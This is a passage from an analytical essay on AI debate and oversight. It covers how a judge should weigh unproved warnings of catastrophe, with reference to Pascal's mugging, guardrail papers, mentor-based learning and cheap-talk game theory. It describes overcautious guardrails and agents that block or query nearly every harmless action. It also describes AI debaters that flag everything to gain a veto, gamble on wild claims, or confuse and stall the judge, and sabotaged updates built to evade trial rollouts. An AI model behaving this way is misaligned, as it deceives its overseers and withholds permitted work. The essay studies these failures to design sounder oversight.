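The simplest limit is a cap on M. Bostrom's Pascal is vulnerable because he admits that his utility function, which measures how good outcomes are, has no upper bound. If the judge never counts any harm as more than a million units, the threshold can't fall below about one in a million, and a challenger gains nothing by claiming a greater harm. A cap is reasonable partly because an action on Earth can't kill more people than there are. But all harms above the cap count the same, so a judge whose cap is the destruction of one city would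 treat the destruction of every city as no worse. If the cap is high enough to avoid this, the threshold may be too low for anyone to tell whether an action's probability of danger is above it.

A judge could instead ignore every probability below some cutoff, such as one in a million. This stops the mugger, but the ignored risks can add up. If each of 10,000 actions a day had a one-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic, the deployment would average three or four catastrophes a year.

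Another answer is to make the probability fall as the claimed harm rises. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason, which *Pascal's Muggle* develops as the "leverage penalty". Very few people can decide the fate of a vast number of others, so the prior probability of being one of them should shrink in proportion to that number. The judge would then give a harm of size M a prior probability of about c/M, for some constant c. A flag with likelihood ratio L raises this to about Lc/M. The expected loss from allowing the action is M times that, or Lc, so it depends on the strength of the evidence but not on the claimed size of the harm. In the running example c is 0.1, so a flag with a ratio of 20 means an expected loss of 2 units, whether the challenger predicts a loss of a thousand units or a billion. The judge compares this with the 1 unit lost by blocking.

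Yudkowsky's main worry about this answer is that an agent might reject good evidence. In his story, the mugger opens a fiery portal in the sky, and the victim still refuses to pay because no evidence could overcome so small a prior. Yudkowsky finds the problem milder than it looks, because if the portal is a billion times likelier when the mugger is honest, the expected benefit of paying rises a billionfold and the victim should pay. But he is uneasy about someone who pays while still believing the mugger is almost certainly lying. He knew of no better prior, but called the problem "wide-open".

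In Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), Pascal protects himself with a probability that falls as fast as the promised reward grows. The mugger then introduces a boss who will arrange for 2ˣ other people to make the same promise of x happy days, which makes the expected reward infinite again. Pascal can choose a probability that falls faster, but his only reason for choosing it is to keep his wallet. A challenger could make the same move by saying that the harm would repeat in every machine that runs the same code. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts something like Pascal's position and defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It concedes that a falling prior would still allow some long-shot gambles.

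A penalty on size is also a poor guide when the judge can see what an action affects. If a plan changes the control software for a grid that supplies 50 million people, the judge can see that it could affect all of them, and shouldn't treat the warning as less credible because the number is large. The penalty makes sense when nobody can check how many people an action could affect.

Hiller and Hasan prefer the "many muggers" reply, which says that a tiny chance of a huge reward for paying a mugger can be ignored if there are many equally good, unmentioned rewards for refusing. Similarly, blocking an action might lead to disaster in some far-fetched way, and this may cancel out the far-fetched danger of allowing it. Yudkowsky objects that the two have no reason to cancel exactly, and with stakes as large as 3↑↑↑3 lives, the slightest imbalance would decide the choice. His objection is strong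 against an agent with unlimited stakes but much weaker once the judge has capped M. The many muggers reply stops working when a flag is real evidence. If a challenger flags dangerous actions 20 times as readily as safe ones, its flag gives the judge a reason to think that allowing the action is riskier than blocking it.

### Harm classes fixed before the debate

Hiller and Hasan's Pascal compares his situation to a game in which two people try to name the higher number, and "the person who goes second can always win". A judge can remove this advantage if, before any debate starts, it draws up a short list of harm classes, each with a fixed value of M. The challenger may argue that an action belongs to a class, but it can't add a larger class or change the values.

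The figures in this table are invented, with F at 1 unit throughout:

| Harm class | M | Base rate | Blocking threshold | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage the company can repair | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Permanent loss of the company's records | 1 million | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in a million | 100 |
| Deaths on a large scale | 1 billion | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion | 1 |

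A graver harm justifies blocking at a lower probability, but if it is also rarer, the judge may still need stronger evidence from a flag. Losing the records is a thousand times as bad as repairable damage but ten thousand times as rare, so the judge needs a likelihood ratio ten times as high to block. A challenger that exaggerates the harm may therefore make its own case harder, provided that the judge uses the base rate for the class of harm the challenger names.

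This is the best answer for a working judge because the debaters argue about what an action can affect instead of how large a number is. A judge who can't estimate the probability of mass death may still be able to check whether a plan affects a water supply. The list will leave out harms that nobody foresaw, so it also needs a class for them, with an M that the challenger can't alter.

Fixed classes don't solve the problem in the last row, where the base rate is a guess. If the true rate is one in 10 billion, a flag about mass death needs a likelihood ratio of 10 to justify blocking. If it is one in 100 million, the judge should block every action before hearing from the challenger. No deployment will run long enough to measure such a rate safely, so for the gravest harms the judge can only apply the formula to a guess.

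### The case for taking small probabilities seriously

A judge can easily stop the mugger by ignoring unlikely disasters, but that has its own dangers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price's reply to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price borrows a comparison from another philosopher, Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false positives to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts accept some false negatives to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case, the heavier burden of proof falls on the side whose error would do more harm. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss warnings of catastrophe have to meet a much higher standard than people who raise them.

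His main historical example is the space shuttle that exploded in January 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, warned the day before the launch that cold weather could make the seals fail. A NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. If a delay would have removed a risk of 1 in 100, then by the formula it was the better choice if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than 99 times as bad as launching late. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the loss would have had to be about 100,000 times as bad.

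The engineers' warning was unproved, but they knew the seals, had predicted the failure six months earlier and could explain how the cold would cause it. The case is a good reason to act on strong evidence that falls short of proof, but we can learn little from it about flags raised without evidence.

Price suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. How strict this limit is depends heavily on what it applies to. If each of 10,000 actions a day carried that risk, a catastrophe would happen about once every three years.

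Price accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection to his principle. He replies that a judge of risk has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny anyway. The first reply is hard to use in a debate, because the challenger is an expert that may gain from misleading the judge. The second may be right about AI in general, but it doesn't help a judge much in assessing one particular action. Price's principle is therefore still a reason to look into unlikely dangers, but the objection still applies to blocking an action on a bare claim.

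### Reassuring arguments can be wrong

A proposer may answer a flag with an argument that the chance of catastrophe is tiny. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg's *Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains why the judge shouldn't take the tiny number at face value. The argument gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument itself is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

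P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of one in a million, which is nearly all of the total risk and makes that total about a thousand times the reported figure.

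One chance in a thousand is not a harsh estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that journals would retract 0.1–1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

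They apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven used an argument with about 30 steps to put the yearly risk from one such process below 2 in a billion. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion. The conclusion was still reassuring despite the flaw, which illustrates that P(X | ¬A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, can be very small.

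For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues take 1,000 expected deaths as an illustrative limit. Even if the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit, and they saw no good basis for assuming that. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies their argument to courts that must review such experiments. It mentions that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of CERN's black-hole analysis, had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error in the reasoning behind such a figure is far larger than the figure itself.

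Critics said that this argument would prohibit everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it and not dropping it seem equally risky. They also accept that their argument might be wrong, but if it has even a 10% chance of being right, the estimated risk should still rise from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

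The judge can use the same formula to work out how far a proposer's reassurance can lower the probability of danger. Suppose a flag has raised that probability to 0.2%, and the proposer then argues that it is one in a million. The judge thinks that one such argument in 100 has a hidden flaw, and that a flawed argument would leave the probability at 0.2%. The probability of danger is then 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 0.002, or about one in 48,000. This is 21 times the proposer's figure but far below the 0.1% threshold, so the judge should allow the action. When M is 1,000, the judge should therefore not ignore a good answer to a flag just because it might have a hidden flaw.

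If M is a million, the same answer isn't enough. The threshold is about one in a million, and the proposer could get below it only if fewer than one such argument in 2,000 were flawed. Few arguments are that reliable. Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, so that a catastrophe requires all of them to fail. A second, independent argument with a 1% chance of a flaw would cut the risk from hidden flaws from 20 in a million to 0.2 in a million. But if the same model produces both arguments, they may well share a flaw, and the second would then reduce the risk much less.

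## What the judge does while a danger claim is unresolved

A judge can use the blocking threshold only if it has some idea of how likely the danger is, and sometimes it has none. Suppose the challenger says that a software update will destroy the company's records, the proposer denies it, and after the last turn the judge still can't tell who is right. The judge may leave that question open, but it still has to decide what to do with the update. It therefore needs a default, which is a rule for handling an action when the danger claim is unresolved.

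### Six defaults

| Default | What it costs | Whom it favours | What it assumes about a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Lets through every danger that nobody could prove | The proposer | Nothing |
| Block | Loses the value of safe actions | The challenger | Going without the action is safe |
| Delay | Loses time, and sometimes the action's whole value | Whoever gains from waiting, usually the challenger | Waiting is safe for as long as the delay lasts |
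| Allow a reduced or reversible version | Shrinks or slows the benefit, and risks some harm | The proposer, in part | The judge can stop or undo the action in time |
| Seek help | Takes up the helper's time and delays the action | Whoever the helper tends to believe | Waiting is safe until the helper answers |
| Declare the debate undecided | Depends on what happens to the action next | Whoever gains from what happens next | Some other rule will supply one |

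In the invented deployment, an action with an unproved flag has a 0.2% probability of being dangerous. Approving it has an expected loss of about 2 units, compared with about 1 for blocking it. A judge who doesn't know the probability has to choose without comparing these losses. Approving when in doubt gives a proposer with a bad plan a reason to keep the debate confused, and blocking when in doubt gives a challenger with a bad objection the same reason.

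Blocking in every doubtful case can't be free of mistakes. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for filters on language models that can produce any finite text. A filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. For some policies no such algorithm exists, so a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't show how often a real filter would make this mistake, but it does mean that better engineering can't always prevent it. The permitted outputs that are blocked may be ones that somebody needed for safety.

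Delay makes sense only if the judge expects to learn something. Suppose holding an action for review loses a quarter of a unit of value, and the judge blocks the action if the review settles nothing. The delay is worthwhile if the review settles more than about a quarter of the flags. If nobody has a further argument to make or a test to run, the delay only postpones the block. Some tests are also dangerous, as Kovařík and Carey point out in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019). Running a suspicious program to see what it does is an example.

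A reduced version often looks like the best of the six options. Suppose the company first installs a flagged update on 1% of its machines, and the slower rollout loses it 0.1 units. If the damage is proportional to the number of machines and shows up at once, a catastrophic update destroys 10 units instead of 1,000. The expected loss is then about 0.12 units, far less than the 1 unit lost by blocking. But if the trial exposes the harm only half the time, the expected loss rises to about 1.1 units and blocking is slightly better. A saboteur would try to keep the trial from exposing anything, for example by designing the update to do damage only after it reaches every machine.

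Some AI agents already get a chance to revise a flagged action. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), an agent whose planned tool use triggers a guardrail can either refuse to continue or propose a safer version, which the guardrail checks again. In one version of the instructions, the feedback leaves out how serious the problem is, so the agent has to judge that itself. Letting the agent revise suits honest mistakes, such as a wrong file name, but is riskier with an agent that means harm, because it can keep revising until something passes.

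OpenAI has used a default of this kind for a whole model. Its Preparedness Framework sets required safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. According to the system card for ChatGPT agent (July 2025), OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry and released it with the safeguards for that level, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under the framework in force at the time, a model at "Critical", the top level, would have needed safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI responded to doubt about ChatGPT agent with restrictions instead of a ban, which is much easier to accept when the product remains useful for most tasks.

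### When waiting is dangerous

Blocking or delaying an action avoids harm only if there is a safe fallback, an alternative known to be safe. Both seem cautious even without one, because people tend to imagine that nothing bad happens while an action is on hold. Leaving last month's software running is usually a safe fallback, but not if intruders have found a hole in it.

Suppose the proposer wants to install a patch that closes such a hole, and the challenger says, without proof, that the patch contains a back door. As before, the flag means a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000 units. But each day without the patch carries a 3% chance that an intruder does the same amount of damage, an expected loss of 30 units. Blocking a safe patch for a day therefore loses 31 units, the usual 1 plus these 30. Blocking a dangerous patch prevents the 1,000-unit loss but leaves the hole open,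 so it saves only 970 units. The blocking threshold rises from about 0.1% to 31/1,001, or about 3.1%. The 0.2% chance is below this new threshold, so the judge should install the patch.

Each hour with the hole open has an expected loss of 1.25 units, whereas installing the patch at once has an expected loss of 2 units. A one-hour review is worthwhile if it is very accurate. A two-hour review would have an expected loss of 2.5 units from the delay alone, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were perfectly accurate.

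These figures assume that the judge knows how likely an intrusion is. If it doesn't, the proposer's warning that intruders will get in today is also an unproved danger claim, and the proposer gains if the judge believes it. The judge then can't apply the rule "when in doubt, avoid the danger", because avoiding either side's danger means accepting the other's. The judge should instead treat waiting as another proposed action, which the challenger has to defend against the same kind of objection.

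The judge should also look for a third option. For example, the company might be able to disconnect the vulnerable machines for the day, with a certain loss of 20 units. At a 0.2% chance of a back door, installing the patch is still much better. If that chance were 5%, installing would have an expected loss of 50 units and waiting about 31, so disconnecting would be best. A fallback known to be safe limits how much the judge can lose by being unsure, so it makes sense to prepare one before any debate begins.

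*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into its rule for blocking. It describes a system that predicts the harm from an action or an answer without having goals of its own. A guardrail takes the logarithm of the ratio between the odds of harm if the system goes ahead and the odds if it abstains. If the result is above a set limit, the system withholds its output, which can trigger a safe fallback. When going ahead has a 0.2% chance of harm and abstaining has a 0.001% chance, the result is about 5.3. For the patch, going ahead has the same 0.2% chance but abstaining has a 3% chance, so the result is about −2.7 and any positive limit would let the patch through. The less dangerous option may still be unacceptable. An action with a 50% chance of disaster would also pass if abstaining were just as dangerous.

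### Debates that end undecided

Debate researchers have mostly thought about questions that can be left unresolved without direct harm. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance, because otherwise debaters may give confident answers to questions that are too hard for them. But the debater has to show that the ignorance is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets in the judge's mind.

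A more exact example is a debate about who wins a long board game, with only 100 moves available. Alice claims ignorance, saying that the losing player can hold out too long for the debate to settle who wins. The two debaters then play the game, and Alice tries to prolong it while Bob tries to finish it. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question. If he can't, Alice has justified her claim.

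A line of play that is too long to finish doesn't by itself justify treating the answer as unknown. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which such lines exist, but one player can avoid them and still prove the answer. The same distinction is useful for danger claims. A challenger may point to a part of an update that nobody can explain. If the proposer shows that this part can't affect anything important, the judge doesn't need an explanation of it to decide whether the update is safe.

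Debate becomes useless if a debater can win on every question by saying that nobody knows. Irving and colleagues think developers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance all the time, but might not notice if a debater gave a confident answer when it should have admitted ignorance and its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out. A judge who blocks actions whenever a debater wins by claiming ignorance has more reason to be strict about when that claim is justified, since almost any new action leaves something unknown.

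In Kovařík and Carey's mathematical model, the higher-scoring debater's answer always becomes the outcome, and ties are broken at random. As a possible extension, they suggest letting the judge ignore "suspicious or uninformative debates". This is a sensible safeguard when someone only wants an answer to a question. When the debate is about an action, ignoring it leaves the judge in the same position as before the challenger spoke, and a debater who was about to lose could prevent that by making the debate uninformative. Kovařík and Carey also find that debaters can have an incentive to confuse the judge or stall to avoid losing.

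In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from the era of Anthropic's Claude 2, Sam Bowman describes a stricter standard. The judge should choose an answer confidently only when there is a "fully satisfactory reason" to believe it. If one debater argued much better but left some of the judge's questions unanswered, the judge can still give each answer a 50% probability. Neither debater gains from this, because their rewards depend on how far the judge leans towards one answer. Bowman is content for many debates to end this way, as long as the judge is right in those it resolves.

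Bowman's group spent months training people to judge debates about long stories they hadn't read. By the later stages, these judges were right about 84% of the time, but they were confidently wrong in 6–7% of cases. When asked what would happen if both AI debaters had missed a danger, Bowman answered that the judge would have to check every step, and that a successful argument would often be close to a proof. Few claims about the safety of a real action will meet that standard, so it amounts to approving or blocking by default, depending on whether undecided actions go ahead.

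### Rejecting what a plausible theory calls harmful

A judge can also be cautious when it estimates the danger, instead of when it chooses a default. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a committee of wise people who each have a different theory of the world. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could ignore the one member who correctly foresees a disaster. If the committee instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, its estimate can't be too low.

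The members of a real committee would not be equally credible, and an absurd theory shouldn't be able to stop everything. The formal rule therefore consults only theories that are plausible enough:

1. Give every theory a prior probability.
2. Update these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive.
3. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it.
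4. Find the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts for the proposed action.
5. Reject the action if that figure is above a limit C.

Suppose the true theory has prior probability P₀ and α is less than δP₀. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays among those consulted, and the estimate in step 4 is never below the true probability of harm. This guarantee holds even if the kind of data changes over time, but it requires the true theory to be on the list from the start, which is a strong assumption about the real world. A simpler version of the rule consults only the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm. It needs every observation to come independently from the same source, and it is guaranteed to work only after enough data, with no indication of how much.

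The rule can be far more cautious than weighing expected losses. Suppose four theories about an update have probabilities of 70%, 25%, 4% and 1%. The first three say it is harmless, and the last gives it a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average probability of catastrophe is 0.05%, so a judge who used that average with a threshold of 0.1% would allow the update. But under the cautious rule with α at 0.005, the judge keeps the last theory, estimates the probability at 5% and rejects the update. Raising α to 0.02 excludes that theory, so the judge allows the update, but it also weakens the guarantee. If the true theory had a prior probability of 10%, the guarantee would hold with about 95% probability at the lower α and only about 80% at the higher one.

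Bengio and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a simulated game. An agent chose repeatedly from ten actions, learning which features of an action earned rewards, but a reward that was too large caused an explosion that killed the agent. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was near 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little, and it rejected very few when α was near 1, so the agent died often. At middling settings, the rule did about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes slightly better or worse. The limit C also mattered a great deal. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of causing an explosion, has a 93% chance of dying, even if its guardrail estimates each risk exactly.

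More data may not correct the overcaution. A theory can fit every observation so far and still wrongly predict that a harmless action will cause harm, for instance that an update will fail on some future date. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit the overcaution such theories cause as their first open problem. They suggest giving the agent a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

### Asking a mentor

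Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. It is never told how close an action came to catastrophe, so it can learn only from the mentor. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is the product of its chances at each step. The aim is for the overall chance to approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which the agent asks falls towards zero.

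The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization, which means that the right action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action y in situation x, and π(x) is the mentor's choice there, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant.

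This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, each with two possible actions, only one of them perfectly safe, and knowing the answer for one kind says nothing about the others. An agent that has asked the mentor about only 1,000 kinds must guess about the rest. In a construction like the one Plaut and colleagues use, each wrong guess might have an average chance of catastrophe of only one in 40,000. Over a million steps, the agent would make about 450,000 wrong guesses and have about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor would be certain to avoid it. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

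The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that is simple enough to learn. Their algorithm then works as follows:

1. Keep a list of rules the mentor might be following, each with a weight.
2. On some steps chosen at random, ask the mentor, and lower the weight of every rule that gave the wrong answer.
3. On other steps, pick a rule at random according to the weights and see which action it recommends.
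4. Take that action if the mentor has already chosen it in a similar situation. Otherwise, ask.

The agent makes few mistakes because it learns the mentor's rule, and the mistakes it still makes do little harm because it asks for help in unfamiliar situations. As the number of steps T grows, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps spent asking go to zero. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the result to agents that must also do useful work when some of their actions can't be undone.

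The agent becomes overcautious when situations are complicated. When situations can differ in many ways, nearly all of them look unfamiliar, and the agent asks about harmless new situations as readily as dangerous ones. If n numbers are needed to describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions in T steps grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the bound for a million steps is 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10. In the second case, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could ask about most of its actions for the first hundred days.

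The methods in both papers need a mentor who is available and almost always safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no such mentor, it may be better to avoid the application. This is a serious problem for debate, because the flags that most need a mentor concern actions that only the debaters understand. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that detecting unfamiliar situations reliably is still a major open problem. Sabotage makes this harder, because a malicious update can differ from last week's safe one by a single line. Unless the similarity measure treats that line as a large difference, the agent will install the update without asking the mentor.

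## How a debater can turn unproved warnings into a veto

In the invented deployment, blocking every flagged action halves the daily loss only because the challenger is honest. A challenger that benefits from blocks has no reason to flag so few safe actions.

### A challenger that gains from every block

Suppose the challenger earns 1 point whenever the judge blocks an action, dangerous or not, and loses nothing for a false flag. Let b₁ be the probability that the judge blocks a flagged action and b₀ the probability that it blocks an unflagged one. The challenger earns an average of b₁ points by flagging an action and b₀ by staying silent. If flagging makes a block any more likely, b₁ is greater than b₀, and the challenger scores highest by flagging every action.

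The judge then receives 10,000 flags a day. The challenger flags every action, dangerous or safe, so the likelihood ratio of a flag drops to 1, down from 20. The probability that a flagged action is dangerous is back to the base rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the blocking threshold. The judge should therefore ignore the flags and allow everything, including the one catastrophic action, which the challenger flagged correctly.

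A compromise, such as blocking one flagged action in ten at random, is still worse than ignoring the flags. The judge would lose about 1,000 units a day to wrongful blocks and another 900 to catastrophes, compared with 1,000 in total if it ignored the flags and 9,999 if it followed a veto rule.

Once the judge ignores flags, the challenger loses nothing by flagging honestly. But honest flags would be worth acting on, so the judge would start blocking again, and the challenger would go back to flagging everything. The only equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, is one where flags never affect the verdict.

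A judge who ignores flags decides by the base rate, which can also suit the challenger. When a class of harm is so grave that the base rate is already above the threshold, the judge blocks everything, and the challenger gets the outcome it wants without persuading anyone.

### Cheap talk

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that nobody can check and that the speaker loses nothing by making. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more the message can reveal. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in part of the proof, but the theorem stands.

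For example, suppose danger runs from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The judge wants precautions that match the danger, and the challenger wants them 10 points higher. If the judge believed exact figures, the challenger would add 10 to each one. But the challenger can credibly say "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above. The judge then sets precautions at 15 or 65, the middle of each range. When the danger is 30, the challenger wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65. Below 30 it prefers the lower setting and above 30 the higher one, so it has no reason to lie. No finer division is possible when the challenger wants precautions 10 points higher than the judge does, and if the gap is 25 points or more, the challenger can't convey anything.

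Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare show how communication depends on the interests of sender and receiver. If they want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, both do as well as they would if the sender talked nonsense. The challenger and judge in the flagging game partly share interests, since both are happy to see a dangerous action blocked. But the challenger's preferences don't depend on the facts, and the judge can only block or allow, so the challenger's flags are as useless to the judge as a direct opponent's would be.

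### What different motives would change

The result assumes that the challenger gains equally from every block, that it loses nothing by raising flags, and that the judge can't check those flags at the time or afterwards. It also assumes that the judge knows all this. A judge who wrongly believes the challenger is honest will keep blocking, which gives the challenger a veto.

Suppose instead that the challenger gains g from a block but also suffers a share s of the judge's losses. Blocking a safe action is then worth g − s to it, and blocking a catastrophic one is worth g + 1,000s. If it thinks an action has probability p of being catastrophic, it wants a block when

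p > (1 − g/s) / 1,001.

With g at zero, this is the judge's own threshold of about 0.1%. If g is half of s, the challenger wants a block at half that probability. If g is at least as large as s, it flags everything, however bad it considers a catastrophe. A challenger must care about wrongful blocks to be selective. If it cares only about preventing disasters, it will flag any action that has any chance of causing one, and its flags will be nearly as uninformative as a selfish challenger's.

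The judge may also face a mix of honest and dishonest challengers that it can't tell apart. If 90% are honest and 10% flag everything, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. Blocking flagged actions does more harm than good once that rate passes about 10%, so the judge should ignore every flag. About 95% of the challengers have to be honest before the flags are worth acting on, so a few dishonest challengers can make the honest ones' flags useless.

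A penalty for false flags could restore some of the lost information by making flags costly.

### Gambling when behind

A challenger may raise a false flag simply because it is losing the debate, even if it has no standing interest in blocks. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a player who is behind may start a large and risky fight. The fight lowers the player's expected score but raises the chance of winning, and only the win counts. They expect the same from debaters whose judge names only a winner. A losing debater might usefully look harder for a subtle argument that turns out to be important, but it might also mislead the judge.

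A warning of catastrophe suits this kind of gamble well. Suppose a challenger is certain to lose narrowly if it keeps arguing honestly. It could instead claim that the action will destroy the company's records. This claim has a 15% chance of convincing the judge, and if it fails, the challenger looks foolish. If only winning matters, the claim is worth making.

Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give one side any score a between −1 and 1 and the other side −a. Suppose the honest loss scores −0.2, and the wild claim scores 0.5 if it succeeds and −0.6 if it fails. With a 15% chance of success, the claim has an expected score of 0.15 × 0.5 − 0.85 × 0.6, or about −0.44, so the challenger does better to accept the narrow loss. However, the judge now has to give reliable scores as well as pick a winner. The remedy also works only on a debater whose goal is a high score. A challenger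 whose goal is to block the action will still gamble, because the action is still either blocked or allowed.

### Evidence that the judge can check

When evidence can be checked, the challenger can no longer say the same thing whatever the facts are. The economics paper *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it.

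Withholding evidence is less of a problem when the judge can infer what was withheld. Suppose every proposer has a test report graded A, B, C or D, which they can show or withhold. If the judge assumed that silent proposers were average, those with an A would show their reports. The average among the silent would fall, so those with a B would show theirs, and then those with a C. Only those with a D would gain nothing by showing theirs. So if proposers care only about approval, a judge who assumes that silent ones have a D learns every grade.

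For this to work, the judge has to know that a report exists and what the proposer wants. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that such a judge may not need competing parties. When the judge is less sophisticated or less informed, competition isn't generally enough, but it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of one of the results, all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known. Debate seems to meet this condition, because the challenger wants to reveal that an action is dangerous and the proposer wants to reveal that it is safe.

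The same reasoning suggests that the judge should block an action only when the challenger shows evidence that a safe action could not produce. Suppose 90% of catastrophic actions leave such evidence. The judge then blocks no safe actions and misses one catastrophe in ten, an average loss of 100 units a day. Even if only half left such evidence, the loss would be 500 units a day, the same as with honest but unproved flags. The challenger also gains nothing by flagging everything, because the judge can ignore any flag without such evidence.

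Under this rule, every danger that leaves no evidence gets through. One example is Christiano's AI system that stages a coup when it sees the factors of a huge number. True evidence can also mislead. A safe update may require an unusual permission, and a dangerous one may have passed hundreds of tests. Both sides can support their case with facts, so the judge needs a way to weigh them.

### Announcing the rule in advance

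Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study a judge who commits to a rule before hearing any arguments. For each pair of arguments, the rule gives the probability that each side wins. The two debaters know the facts, care only about winning, and can use only arguments that the facts allow. Either debater can always do nothing, which Heckett and Conitzer call the default action. In their terms, an unproved warning is worth no more than the default action, because the challenger can raise it whatever the facts are.

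In the most general version, the error of a rule is

error = Σ P(s) × d(s) × w(s),

where P(s) is the probability of situation s, w(s) is the probability that the wrong side wins in it, and d(s) is how much worse that is for the judge. In the invented deployment, d is 1,000 when the action is catastrophic and 1 when it is safe. A rule that always favours the proposer has an error of 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 per action, and one that always favours the challenger has an error of about 1.

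Heckett and Conitzer's main example is a politician who wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Two biased economists each submit four historical cases. The politician can check these eight cases but has no time to survey the rest. Of the 40 relevant rises, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other. Since both can easily find four cases, the politician can't tell from the eight cases who has more.

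The politician can find out by announcing an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven-letter names. The economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit. An economist with 32 cases can choose four of them in 35,960 ways, over 500 times the 70 ways available to an economist with 8.

How well this works depends on what the economists know about each other:

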